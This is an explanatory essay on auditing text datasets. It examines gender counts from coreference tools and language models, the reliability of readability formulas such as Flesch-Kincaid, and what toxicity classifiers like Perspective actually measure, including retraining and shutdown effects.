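An auditor can now ask a general-purpose language model which names and pronouns in a text refer to the same person, but this isn't always an improvement. In a 2025 contest on coreference in several languages, specialised systems clearly beat language models, as the linguist Hartmann (2026) recounts in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*. The team with the best language model needed about a day and a half to process data that a conventional pipeline handled in 16 minutes, a difference that matters for a dataset with millions of documents.

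Language models have become much better at interpreting "they". Hartmann tested more than 40 combinations of models and prompts on whether "they" in 174 Reddit comments meant several people, a person in general (as in "any expert worth their salt") or one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, got 94.5% right. The majority vote of 48 people with some background in language study got 86.2%, though one person got 95.7%. Kimi K3 did worse when "they" meant one specific person, the use that matters for counting non-binary people, than when it meant several people.

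Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, tested five language models on neopronouns, newly coined pronouns such as "xe" and "ze". The models read which pronouns a character uses, then filled a gap in a sentence. GPT-4o chose correctly at least 95% of the time for every pronoun, whereas models in an earlier version of the test had averaged 7.6% on neopronouns. Some models' results still depended heavily on the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 got 24% of the sentences with "they" right without examples in the prompt, and 99.7% with them.

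In another task, the models read a short text with a name and a pronoun and had to infer the person's gender from the pronoun. GPT-4o was right 99.2% of the time. When the name was typical of the other gender, Claude 4 Sonnet recognised 91.5% of the people with female pronouns as women, but only 41.7% of those with male pronouns as men. An audit with this model would therefore tend to undercount men among people whose names and pronouns don't match, though such people are rare in most text.

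A more common problem is that language models supply a gender where the text gives none. In *ProText*, Kotek, Bowler and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts. When a text used "he" or "she" for its main character, the models changed the person's gender in less than 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she" in line with stereotypes, and they preferred "he" where no stereotype applied. They also added genders for first-person authors. One author who had described a visit to the barber became a client with "his hair and beard trimmed".

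Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025), in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, found a similar preference in the probabilities that a model assigns to words. After a sentence about a gender-neutral group such as "athletes", Qwen2.5 assigned "men" about three times the probability of "women" in the next sentence. Neither experiment involved counting, but a language model that labels people's gender for an audit could show the same preference. It would then count people whom a conventional tool leaves out, mostly as men.

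### People whom the count leaves out

In one *ePiC* story, Mike tells his friend Josh about a problem, and all the pronouns refer to Mike. A pipeline that infers gender only from pronouns, like the one for the German newspaper taz, would count Mike and miss Josh. Looking up names, as the Gender Gap Tracker does, would count both. But name lookup also introduces new errors, and Torabi Asr and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how far their tools favour traditional Western names.

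Another ePiC story, about a disease that kills thousands of people while doctors tell everyone to wash their hands, has no gendered mentions. According to *ePiC*, the 26% of stories without a majority have equal numbers of male and female mentions. That group may include stories with none of either, such as this one or those whose narrator is only ever "I", so a reader can't tell how many of them actually balance men and women.

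The people left out could change the overall share considerably. Suppose a fifth of all references to people in ePiC show no gender that the tool can detect. The 61% male share then describes only the other four fifths. The male share of all references would be 49% if the missing ones were all to women and 69% if they were all to men. Neither extreme is likely, but the calculation requires no assumption about who the missing people are. An auditor can do the same for any dataset by counting and reporting the references to people that have no gender label.

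Non-binary people are missing for a different reason, since a count with two categories doesn't include them. In GICoref, 35% of the pronouns are "they" and 18% are neopronouns. The systems found about 90% of the uses of "they" but only about 13% of the neopronouns, and two of the five never recognised a neopronoun. Even a tool that finds a "they" may not link it to anyone. In Winogender, the 2011 system linked "they" to the person with the occupation in only 1% of sentences.

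The Gender Gap Tracker puts less than 1% of the people quoted in a third category, "other", which combines non-binary people with people whose names don't reveal a gender. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often Canadian newspapers quote non-binary people. The tracker also counts a non-binary person as a woman if the database lists their name as female, unless someone has entered a correction.

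### Mentions are not independent observations

A large number of mentions can make a gender share look more precise than it is, because mentions of the same character are not independent. Once a writer decides that the main character is a man, every "he", "him" and "his" that refers to him follows from that one decision.

Stories by the same person may also resemble each other, since some people write mostly about men or about themselves. *ePiC*'s crowd workers wrote an average of 15 stories each, but one of them wrote 168. If that worker wrote only about men and used an average number of gendered mentions, the male share in everyone else's stories would be about 58%.

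How much this matters depends on how consistent the writers are. Here are the 95% margins of error around 61% under three assumptions, taking five gendered mentions per story for illustration:

| Assumption | Independent observations | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Every mention is a separate choice | 12,500 | ±0.9 points |
| Every story has one gender throughout | 2,500 | ±1.9 points |
| Every worker always writes about the same gender | at most 102 | ±9.5 points |

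The last row has 102 observations because the 166 workers wrote unequal numbers of stories. The effective number is the square of the total number of stories divided by the sum of the squares of each worker's stories. Because one worker wrote 168 stories, it can't exceed 102, however evenly the others shared the rest. With 102 observations, the interval would run from 51.5% to 70.5%, which just excludes parity. The true margin must be smaller, since few people always write about the same gender, but it is probably larger than one calculated from mentions or stories.

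The same problem affects much larger datasets. Rao and Taboada explain that the Gender Gap Tracker counts a person again in every article, and the same people recur across newspapers and months. Donald Trump accounts for 15,746 of the 140,156 quotations from the most-quoted men. A different election result could have shifted thousands of quotations from men to women. Tests of coreference systems have this weakness too. The feminine scores on OntoNotes are based on 1,095 pronoun-name pairs, but these belong to only 104 groups of mentions.

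These margins matter if someone concludes that crowd workers prefer male characters, or that ePiC is more male than another dataset. To estimate the margin, an auditor can draw workers at random, each with all of their stories, recalculate the share, and repeat this many times. The margins don't apply to a claim about the 2,500 stories alone, because the audit covered all of them and the only uncertainty is the tool's error.

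## What does a readability score say about a text?

Gender counts go wrong mainly because tools miss or mislabel people. A readability formula needs only the numbers of words, sentences and syllables in a text, which sounds much safer. But these counts can also go badly wrong, and even correct counts can be a poor guide to how hard a text is to understand. (The formulas concern human readers. Whether language models learn more easily from simple text is a different question.)

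### The two Flesch formulas

The reading ease formula in the *ePiC* audit comes from Rudolf Flesch's *A new readability yardstick* (1948):

Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Words, sentences and syllables are counted over the whole text, so the first ratio is average sentence length and the second is average word length in syllables. Each extra word per sentence lowers the score by about one point, and each extra tenth of a syllable per word lowers it by about 8.5 points.

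The Flesch-Kincaid formula uses the same two averages but gives an American school grade, so a higher number means harder text. Grade 8, for example, is for 13- and 14-year-olds.

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

In *The Use of Readability Metrics in Legal Text*, Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2024) reviewed 34 studies of legal and regulatory documents, most of them about medical consent forms, and found that researchers used this formula more than any other.

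The two formulas can disagree about which of two texts is easier, because the grade formula gives sentence length almost three times as much weight, relative to word length, as the reading ease formula does. Suppose one text averages 10 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word, and another averages 20 words and 1.4 syllables. The second text ranks as easier by reading ease (68.1 against 61.3) but harder by grade (8.7 against 7.2).

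The weights differ because they were fitted to different readers. Flesch chose his to fit American schoolchildren's results on the McCall-Crabbs lessons, a set of short passages with multiple-choice questions. The website Readability Formulas describes how three researchers later recalculated the formula with newer editions of the lessons, but the 1948 version is still the usual one.

The grade formula comes from the US Navy, whose training manuals were too hard for many of the people who had to use them. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, tested 531 enlisted personnel at four technical schools. Each person took a standard reading test, which gave them a reading grade, and then tried to fill the gaps in nine of 18 training-manual passages with every fifth word missing. The researchers set a passage's grade at the level where half the readers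 at that grade filled at least 35% of the gaps correctly. Earlier research had found that this score corresponds to about 75% on a multiple-choice test. They then used regression to find the weights that best predicted the 18 passage grades from sentence length and syllables per word.

Eighteen passages is a small sample, and their grades ranged only from 5.5 to 16.3. None of them covered electronics, because most electronics manuals were classified. Kincaid and colleagues described the result as "specifically for Navy use", but most people who use it today are not writing for Navy readers.

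### Other formulas

Most other formulas also combine a measure of sentence length with a measure of word difficulty, but they count different things.

| Formula | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Dale-Chall | Words per sentence, and the share of words that are not on a list of 3,000 familiar words |
| SMOG | Words of three or more syllables in 30 sentences |
| Coleman-Liau | Letters per 100 words, and sentences per 100 words |
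| Automated Readability Index | Characters per word, and words per sentence |

The Dale-Chall list contains words that American fourth graders (aged 9 or 10) could understand, according to Readability Formulas. Dale-Chall is therefore the only formula in the table that measures whether words are familiar. "Quark" has one syllable, so Flesch's formula treats it like "bread", but Dale-Chall counts it as difficult. The reverse happens with "grandmother", which is long but familiar.

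A SMOG grade is the square root of the number of long words, plus 3. The formula isn't suitable for a single *ePiC* story, which has far fewer than 30 sentences. The Coleman-Liau grade is 0.0588 times the number of letters per 100 words, minus 0.296 times the number of sentences per 100 words, minus 15.8.

The formulas can give very different grades to the same text. Flesch's original formula put one of the Navy passages, about the construction of rope, at grade 10 to 12, while the Automated Readability Index put it at grade 16.7. Kincaid and colleagues recalculated the older formulas on the same 18 passages partly so that they would give similar results for Navy text.

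### A story without full stops

A story of 65 words and 90 syllables in four sentences is about as long as an average *ePiC* story. If the writer left out the full stops, or a file conversion removed them, software would treat the story as one long sentence. The table shows how this error and smaller ones would change the scores from both Flesch formulas.

| Story | Sentences counted | Reading ease | Grade |
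|---|---|---|---|
| 65 words, correct count | 4 | 73.2 | 7.1 |
| One false sentence break | 5 | 76.5 | 5.8 |
| One full stop missing | 3 | 67.7 | 9.2 |
| All full stops missing | 1 | 23.7 | 26.1 |
| 129 words, all full stops missing | 1 | −41.5 | 51.1 |

The first four rows contain the same words, but the story's grade level rises from that of a 12-year-old to one above the highest school grade. A person would find the unpunctuated version more annoying to read, but wouldn't need 19 more years of school to understand it.

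The last row is a longer story (179 syllables in total) with nearly the same number of syllables per word, and its score equals the lowest in the *ePiC* audit. Ghosh and Srivastava don't give a cause for their minimum, but missing punctuation seems the most plausible cause. With ordinary sentences of 16 words, a story would need an average of 2.7 syllables per word to score −41.5, which is about twice the rate in the example and far above ordinary English. A story could also reach that score with somewhat longer words and fewer missing full stops. The crowd workers were asked to stay preferably within 100 words, and an unpunctuated story of exactly 100 words would need 1.74 syllables per word. Anyone with the dataset could check by finding the story and reading it.

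Removing the full stops from the 65-word story raises its Coleman-Liau grade by only 1.4, compared with 19 for Flesch-Kincaid. The difference arises because Coleman-Liau uses sentences per 100 words, which can't fall below zero, while Flesch-Kincaid uses words per sentence, which can grow without limit. An auditor could therefore calculate both grades for every text and check those where Flesch-Kincaid is far higher, since many of them will have lost their punctuation.

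### Differences between programs

Two programs can implement the same formula and still give different scores, because they count syllables and sentences differently. Some programs look up each word in a pronouncing dictionary. Others count groups of vowels, which gives "created" two syllables instead of three. Unless they have a rule for silent letters, they also give "baked" two syllables instead of one. If a program counts 95 syllables in the 65-word story instead of 90, the reading ease falls from 73.2 to 66.7.

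Some words have more than one correct syllable count. People pronounce "eventually" with four or five syllables, and in one 52-word *ePiC* story that uses the word, the choice changes the readability score by 1.6 points.

When people did the counting by hand, the same formula could give the same text different scores. Kincaid and colleagues cite a study in which people repeated their counts for Flesch's formula, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.79. (A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.) For the Automated Readability Index, which doesn't require counting syllables, the correlation was 0.99. Modern programs don't have this problem, but scores from different programs may not be comparable. *ePiC* doesn't name the software behind its scores.

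Sentences are hard to count because a full stop can also follow an abbreviation or separate the digits of a number. In *Klassifizierung der Textkomplexität von Chatbot-Antworten mittels Transformer-Modellen*, a German thesis on the difficulty of chatbot answers, Klepp (2022) tried several programs for splitting text into sentences. The best had an F1 of 0.98, but he had first removed headings, incomplete list items and control characters. He also deleted all two-word sentences because most were errors.

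Klepp found that his software could run the items of a bulleted list together into one sentence when it extracted text from web pages, so he used only ordinary paragraphs. A dataset that includes lists, menus or tables may contain many of these false sentences, which would make it look harder to read than it is.

These errors matter most in short texts. According to notes from the University of North Carolina (UNC), Flesch's original procedure used three 100-word passages. An average *ePiC* story is shorter than one of these passages, so a single wrong sentence break can change its grade level by one or two years.

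### What a mean hides

We can't tell from *ePiC*'s mean reading ease of 66.5 how many of the stories are in the plain-English band. If half the stories scored 90 and the other half 43, the mean would be the same. *ePiC* also reports the range, but a range depends on only two stories, so one odd text can easily distort it. The median and a few percentiles would be more informative.

Outliers mostly pull the mean down, since scores have an upper limit but no lower one. If 50 of the 2,500 stories had lost all their full stops and so scored 50 points too low, the mean would be one point too low. That is a small error for the dataset as a whole. But the wrong scores would be a serious problem for somebody using them to pick out difficult stories, because those 50 would be near the top of the list.

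The result also depends on whether the auditor scores each text separately or the whole dataset at once. Suppose a dataset consists of the 65-word story and its unpunctuated copy. Their mean score is 48.5, but if the auditor joins them into one text of 130 words and five sentences, the score is 63.3. Both figures are valid, but they describe different things, so two audits are comparable only if they used the same method.

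### Do the scores agree with readers?

Cunningham, Hiebert and Mesmer (2018), in *Investigating the validity of two widely used quantitative text tools*, describe a longstanding consensus that a readability formula should be judged by how well it predicts readers' comprehension. The older formulas did fairly well by that standard. Kincaid and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.70 between the formulas' scores and schoolchildren's results on reading tests, so the formulas accounted for about half of the variation in those results. They expected a lower correlation for sailors and training manuals.

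Most recent studies instead compare the formulas with people's opinions about difficulty, which are easier to collect than test results. The formulas do worse in these comparisons. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) tested eight formulas on 60 summaries of ten scientific papers, some written by experts and the others by the language model GPT-3. People had rated each summary from 1 (hard to read) to 5 (easy). Dale-Chall had the highest correlation with the average ratings (0.37), just ahead of Coleman-Liau (0.36). Flesch reading ease reached 0.29 and Flesch-Kincaid only 0.16. Linsear Write, which sorts words into easy and hard by their number of syllables, had a correlation of −0.06, no better than guessing.

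Cachola and colleagues also had five language models rate the summaries, and the models' correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.56. This comparison slightly favours the models because the researchers tried three prompts and reported the one that worked best on these same summaries. That prompt included an instruction to give a low score to text that requires expert knowledge.

Sixty summaries are also too few to rank the formulas with confidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.40 for Flesch-Kincaid's correlation of 0.16, and from about 0.13 to 0.57 for Dale-Chall's 0.37. Still, a correlation near 0.70 is unlikely for these summaries.

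*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) tested the formulas on five English datasets. One contains science summaries from the same collection that Cachola and colleagues used, so it isn't independent evidence. CLEAR is a set of literary and informational excerpts that people compared in pairs. Two contain answers that GPT-4 or humans wrote to "why" questions, and people assigned each answer to elementary school, high school or graduate level. The last, ScienceQA, contains science lessons and explanations for American school grades 1 to 12. Belem and colleagues used rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the texts. A positive number in this table means the measure tends to agree with the human labels.

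| Measure | Science summaries | CLEAR | GPT-4 answers | Human answers | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Number of difficult words | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Flesch reading ease | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
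| SMOG | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Language model (Llama 3.3) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

CLEAR is probably the best guide to *ePiC*, since it includes fiction. Flesch-Kincaid's rank correlation of 0.36 there means that it puts two randomly chosen excerpts in the same order as the human judges about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Belem and colleagues had Llama 3.3 rate each excerpt from 0 to 100, the correlation rose to 0.59, or about 80% of pairs. That model dates from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

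The first column also suggests why Flesch-Kincaid does so badly on scientific summaries. The harder summaries have, if anything, slightly shorter sentences, and the formula gives sentence length a lot of weight. Flesch reading ease uses the same counts but gives sentence length less weight, and its correlation is twice as high.

A plain count of difficult words does better than all of the formulas on three of the datasets. Length explains part of this. In the GPT-4 answers, even the total number of words has a correlation of 0.46, because people tended to assign longer answers to a higher level. Word count wouldn't work as a general measure of difficulty, since its correlation in CLEAR is close to zero.

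An earlier result looked even better for language models. In *Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4*, Trott and Rivière (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo rate all 4,724 excerpts in CLEAR, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the teachers' judgments. This is an ordinary correlation, so it isn't comparable with the rank correlations in the table. Two random halves of the human judgments had a correlation of only 0.63 with each other.

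Each half of the teachers' judgments is noisier than the full set because it contains fewer judgments. If the halves correlate at 0.63, a perfect measure of what the teachers had in common could correlate with the full average at about 0.88. GPT-4 came closer to that limit than any formula did but stayed below it, so its result doesn't mean that it judged readability better than the teachers did.

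### When a formula is good enough

Formulas have advantages over language models. They take very little computing power, even on billions of words, and anyone with the same text and program can reproduce the result. Language models are slower, and their ratings can be coarse. Belem and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 100, but three values made up 81% of the scores on ScienceQA. Cachola and colleagues add that it is hard to know why a model gives a particular rating, and that models have biases.

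Readability formulas work best for ranking texts of the same kind for the same readers. Kincaid and colleagues report that US Air Force personnel found technical material easier to understand when it was at grade 8 on the Automated Readability Index. The Air Force then required the narrative parts of the manuals for one transport aircraft to be at grade 10 or below. This requirement could work even if the grades were inexact, as long as lower grades meant easier manuals.

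Comparisons between different kinds of text are much less safe. Cachola and colleagues ranked ten collections of scientific writing from easiest to hardest by their average Flesch-Kincaid grade. Summaries for children came first, as expected, with a grade of 8.4. Computer science abstracts came second with 11.5, ahead of news reports about science with 15.0. Llama 3.3 ranked the abstracts last, and most readers would probably agree.

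A formula also becomes less useful once writers try to get a good score. Cutting a sentence in half always improves its Flesch score, even if the reader then has to work out how the halves are connected. Cachola and colleagues cite earlier work showing that small edits can improve the scores without making a text much easier to read. This is less of a concern for *ePiC*, because its crowd workers presumably weren't trying to improve their Flesch scores.

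### What the formulas don't measure

"Mat the on sat cat the" has the same Flesch score as "The cat sat on the mat." Shuffling all the sentences in a novel, or all the words within each sentence, would not change its score, because the formulas don't measure coherence or meaning.

Readability formulas also don't account for what a reader already knows. Cachola and colleagues discuss a medical abstract about the "serum level of GCDC in obstructive jaundice patients". It scores at grade 10, partly because abbreviations such as "GCDC" and "SPE" are short, but the language model gave it the lowest rating, 1 out of 5. The model gave 4 out of 5 to a summary for children about generating electricity from artificial leaves. That summary scores at grade 16.5, probably in part because of long words such as "electricity" and "harvesting".

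Explaining a difficult term helps the reader, but the formulas don't account for this. One summary, which explains "acute respiratory distress syndrome" as a very serious lung disease, got an average rating of 4.05 out of 5 from people, but its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 13.9, which is college level. Kincaid and colleagues raised a similar problem in 1975, when they suggested that technical terms would make Navy manuals look harder than they were because readers get used to terms that recur.

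Belem and colleagues looked at the reasons people gave for assigning 90 of GPT-4's answers to a school level. Wording was the most common reason, so the formulas do measure something readers care about. But people also gave reasons that a syllable count reflects only by coincidence. They justified the elementary level by pointing to examples and analogies, and the higher levels by saying that a topic belongs to a later stage of education.

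*ePiC* is an extreme case, because its stories have an unstated second meaning. In one story, Bob cheats on his girlfriend and she leaves him. A few years later he cheats on his wife, and she leaves him too. The story has a reading ease of 91 and a grade of 3, so a typical nine-year-old could read it. The story's point is that those who do not learn from history are doomed to repeat it, and a child could understand every sentence without seeing this.

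Adults can also miss the point of a story. Ghosh and Srivastava showed crowd workers 100 stories with five proverbs each, and the workers chose the right proverb 78.7% of the time. The wrong options were deliberately confusing, and in 15 of the 64 errors the chosen proverb fitted the story equally well. But some workers didn't know the proverbs. In one story, a woman's fiancé keeps finding excuses not to set a wedding date. The intended proverb was "Jam tomorrow and jam yesterday, but never jam today", but people often chose the one about the course of true love.

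*ePiC* presents its Flesch scores as a measure of "language complexity", which is fair. The scores would be a misleading measure of how hard the dataset is, because almost all of its difficulty lies in interpretation.

Readability may not be a single property. Trott and Rivière point out that it can mean different things to someone who writes a product manual and someone who chooses books for a school. If so, no single score can measure what both of them mean by it.

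### Trained classifiers

An auditor can also use a classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise difficult text. Gienapp and colleagues used one to sort a sample of 385,467 paragraphs from the German Commons into four levels of difficulty. Everyday language made up 65% of the sample, special language (the language of experts) 30%, and the two simplified levels together 5%. Special language was most common in scientific text (63.8%), and everyday language in web text (81.4%). Gienapp and colleagues call this distribution balanced, which seems generous given how little of the text is simplified.

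In *Model Card for text-complexity-classification*, krupper, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports a very high F1 score of 0.982 for the classifier. But the labels used to calculate it don't come from readers who judged the difficulty of the individual texts.

According to Klepp, each text got the level of the website or collection it came from. Some of the easiest texts came from a celebrity blog and parts of the Bible in "Leichte Sprache", a form of German for people with learning difficulties. A children's encyclopedia counted as simple, newspapers and speeches in parliament as everyday language, and the civil code and scientific abstracts as special language. The easiest level has some evidence of comprehension behind it, because people with learning difficulties are supposed to check a text before it can be called "Leichte Sprache". But one of Klepp's sources was a public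 wiki without consistent checks.

Klepp worried that the classifier would learn topics instead of difficulty and, for example, treat any text about celebrities as easy. So he split all the texts into sentences and joined random sentences from the same level into new texts, most of them no longer than 28 words. This breaks up the articles, but a sentence about a pop star still contains the star's name and still appears mostly among the easy texts. The shuffling also left the training texts without coherence, so the classifier can't have learned to measure it, and Flesch's formula doesn't measure it either.

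The German Commons is also very different from the training texts. Most of it is historical newspapers and books that software has converted from scanned pages, with some errors. Klepp's examples of everyday language came largely from newspaper articles from 2021 and parliamentary speeches since 2012. The classifier may label old spellings, outdated words and scanning errors as special language because its training texts contained few of them. If so, the 30% figure is too high, but only a sample of paragraphs labelled by people could show by how much.

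Finally, the percentages describe the sample better than they describe the dataset. Gienapp and colleagues took up to 10,000 paragraphs from each of 41 sources, whatever its size, and they don't mention weighting the results. Legal text makes up 2% of the tokens in the German Commons but could be as much as 29% of the sample, because it comes from 11 sources. News makes up 47% of the tokens but about 10% of the sample. An estimate for the whole dataset would have to weight each source by its size.

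## What does a toxicity classifier count as toxic?

A toxicity classifier learns what to count as toxic from labelled examples, so an auditor can't inspect its definition directly, as they could with a readability formula. The auditor has to look at which texts the developers collected, who labelled them, and what instructions the labellers followed.

### From labelled texts to a verdict

Developers first collect texts, often by searching for words that are likely to occur in toxic comments, because such comments are rare on most platforms. In the sample from Davidson and colleagues' lexicon search, 76% of the tweets were offensive and only 16.6% were inoffensive. Risch, Schmidt and Krestel (2021), in *Data Integration for Toxic Comment Classification*, put more than 40 toxic comment datasets into one format. They warn that a model may simply learn the search terms. In one dataset, every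 hateful tweet contains a keyword such as "refugee" or a hashtag such as "#banislam", because its makers searched for those terms to find the tweets.

People then label the texts using a written definition, which they may not apply as intended. The definition that Davidson and colleagues used covers insults to any targeted group, but the coders tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hateful and sexist slurs as merely offensive. The classifier learned the same distinction, so its failure to find hate speech in *ePiC* is especially weak evidence that the dataset contains no sexist insults.

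Next, a model learns to predict the labels. Logistic regression weighs words and short phrases separately. Newer classifiers usually start from a language model already trained on a large amount of text, so they can also take account of how the words fit together.

A threshold on the model's score determines which texts count as toxic. The score usually reflects how likely the label is to apply, not how bad the text is, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that many people would miss. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration, gives the score's failure to measure severity as its main reason for not using Perspective.

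### Hate speech, offensive language, profanity and toxicity

These terms overlap, and researchers don't use them consistently. The datasets that Risch and colleagues collected have 162 different labels, or 126 after merging those with similar names. Hardly any two datasets by different researchers have the same set. These invented examples show the usual distinctions:

| Example | Kind | Reason |
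|---|---|---|
| "This damn printer has jammed again." | Profanity | It contains a swear word but attacks nobody. |
| "Shut up, you idiot." | Offensive language | It insults a person, but not as a member of a group. |
| "People from that country are vermin." | Hate speech | It attacks a whole group. |
| "Did you even finish school?" | Toxicity | It is rude enough to drive someone out of a discussion. |

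Toxicity is the broadest category, and the second and third examples are toxic too.

### Five classifiers compared

Jigsaw, a Google unit, trained Perspective on online comments that people had labelled. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) describes how Jigsaw first trained a large multilingual model, then trained smaller single-language models to imitate it. Detoxify is a free, downloadable program. Its developers trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw had organised, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, Detoxify tends to score swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, so it might flag the sentence about the printer.

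HateBERT is the language model BERT, trained further on comments from banned Reddit communities. *ToxiGen* (2022) adapts it to subtler hate by training it on statements about minority groups written by another language model, GPT-3. *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023) reports that there are 274,186 of these statements, covering 13 groups. The training labels come from the prompts rather than from people, so a statement counts as toxic if its prompt was meant to produce toxic text, even if GPT-3 wrote something harmless. Training on these imperfect labels still improved HateBERT's results on three datasets of human-written text.

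Celadon, a classifier for historical text, is designed to detect violence, as well as bias related to race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) used the language model Llama 3.1 to label passages from old books and newspapers in nine languages, then trained Celadon on the labels. They deliberately disregarded slurs in the labelling so that the classifier would respond to biased ideas instead of particular words.

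| Classifier | Training texts | Source of the labels | What it is meant to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Tweets with terms from a hate-speech lexicon | Crowd workers | Hatred or insults aimed at a group, with a separate label for offensive language |
| Perspective | Online comments | People, about whom Jigsaw published little | Comments likely to make people leave a discussion |
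| Detoxify | Comments from Wikipedia and news sites | Crowd workers | Much the same as Perspective |
| HateBERT with *ToxiGen* | Statements by GPT-3 about minority groups | The prompts for GPT-3 | Toxic statements about a group, including subtle ones |
| Celadon | Historical books and newspapers | Llama 3.1 | Bias against groups, and violence |

Two audits that both report a "toxicity rate" may have measured different things. For example, "Shut up, you idiot" is toxic by Perspective's definition but should score zero in all of Celadon's categories.

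### Perspective's definition

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In 83 of them, researchers compared it with other classifiers or with human labels, and another 18 are critiques. In the other 140, more than half the total, researchers used it as a measuring instrument to evaluate language models (61 papers), study online discussions (50) or filter training text (29). The results of these 140 papers therefore depend on what Perspective counts as toxic.

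Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for labellers required only one of these conditions. In an online forum about a crime novel, for example, "You idiot, it was obviously the butler" is rude, but nobody would leave over it among friends. "The butler did it" is polite, but readers who haven't finished the book may leave. Labellers following the instructions could mark both comments as toxic, although neither meets Jigsaw's public definition.

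The wording seems to have varied between projects. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), a study of language models as annotators, uses a looser version, which counts a comment as toxic if it is disrespectful "or otherwise very likely to make a user leave". Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, quote stricter definitions from Civil Comments, a collection of news comments that Jigsaw used in one of its competitions. Under those definitions, a toxic comment must be both disrespectful and very likely to make a user leave.

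It is also uncertain whether toxic comments make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, and a study of Twitter in which toxic conversations grew larger than others. These findings suggest that the same comment can repel some readers and attract others, and a single score can't represent both effects. They don't refute the definition, since people can keep scrolling through a feed and still avoid joining an argument.

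Some researchers have also used the toxicity score to measure things that the definition doesn't cover. Hartmann and colleagues describe a test that compared Perspective's scores with human judgments of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

### What a score of 0.7 means

Perspective returns a score between 0 and 1, and some researchers count a text as toxic if it scores 0.7 or higher. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, so reading 0.7 as a 70% chance that a text is toxic could only be right for a similar dataset.

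Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities on a dataset in which half the texts are toxic. Of every ten texts that score 0.7, seven are toxic and three are not. Now take a dataset in which only 5% of texts are toxic, so there are 19 non-toxic texts for every toxic one. If the texts are otherwise similar, 57 non-toxic texts will get that score for every seven toxic ones. A text that scores 0.7 then has an 11% chance of being toxic, not 70%.

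Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its documentation doesn't mention. An average *ePiC* story would fit, but Perspective would score less than a tenth of a 1,000-word web page. An auditor could split long documents into short pieces, but would then have to decide how to combine the scores.

### What unannounced retraining did

Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, since slurs and coded language change, but it didn't announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of these updates on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. Researchers prompt a language model with the first part of each sentence and check whether its continuation is toxic.

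The original scores dated from before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same text again in February 2023. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although Pozzobon and colleagues report 49%. Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic. The collection was built with 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of the score range, but under the 2023 scores the top quarter contained only 5,228.

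The newer version may well have been more accurate, though the drop doesn't show whether it was. Mixing old and new scores can still mislead researchers. If they score a new language model's output today and compare it with published scores for an older model, the new model can look less toxic even if both write equally toxic text.

This happened in HELM, a public benchmark that compared 37 language models, when it was only about six months old. After rescoring, the share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. In the ranking from least to most toxic, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd because its share of toxic output fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

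### After Perspective closes

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026 and isn't offering help with moving to another tool. After the closure, nobody will be able to use Perspective to rescore an old dataset or compare a new one with it. The oldest audits already couldn't be repeated exactly, because Jigsaw had replaced the versions they used.

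Hartmann and colleagues have published an archive of Perspective scores for 5,897,618 texts from 77 datasets. They collected the scores between May and August 2026. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts and the tweets of Davidson and colleagues, and about a third of it comes from Civil Comments. Each text has six scores, for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. The archive doesn't contain the texts, so users have to get them from the original datasets, and some social media posts are no longer available.

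An auditor can run a new classifier on the archived texts and work out how its scores correspond to Perspective's, which would help to connect new audits with recent ones. But the correspondence may not hold for other kinds of text, since two tools can give similar scores on tweets but not on novels. An auditor also cannot use the archive to explain a score from 2020, because it contains only Perspective's scores from the summer of 2026.

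### Language models with a written definition

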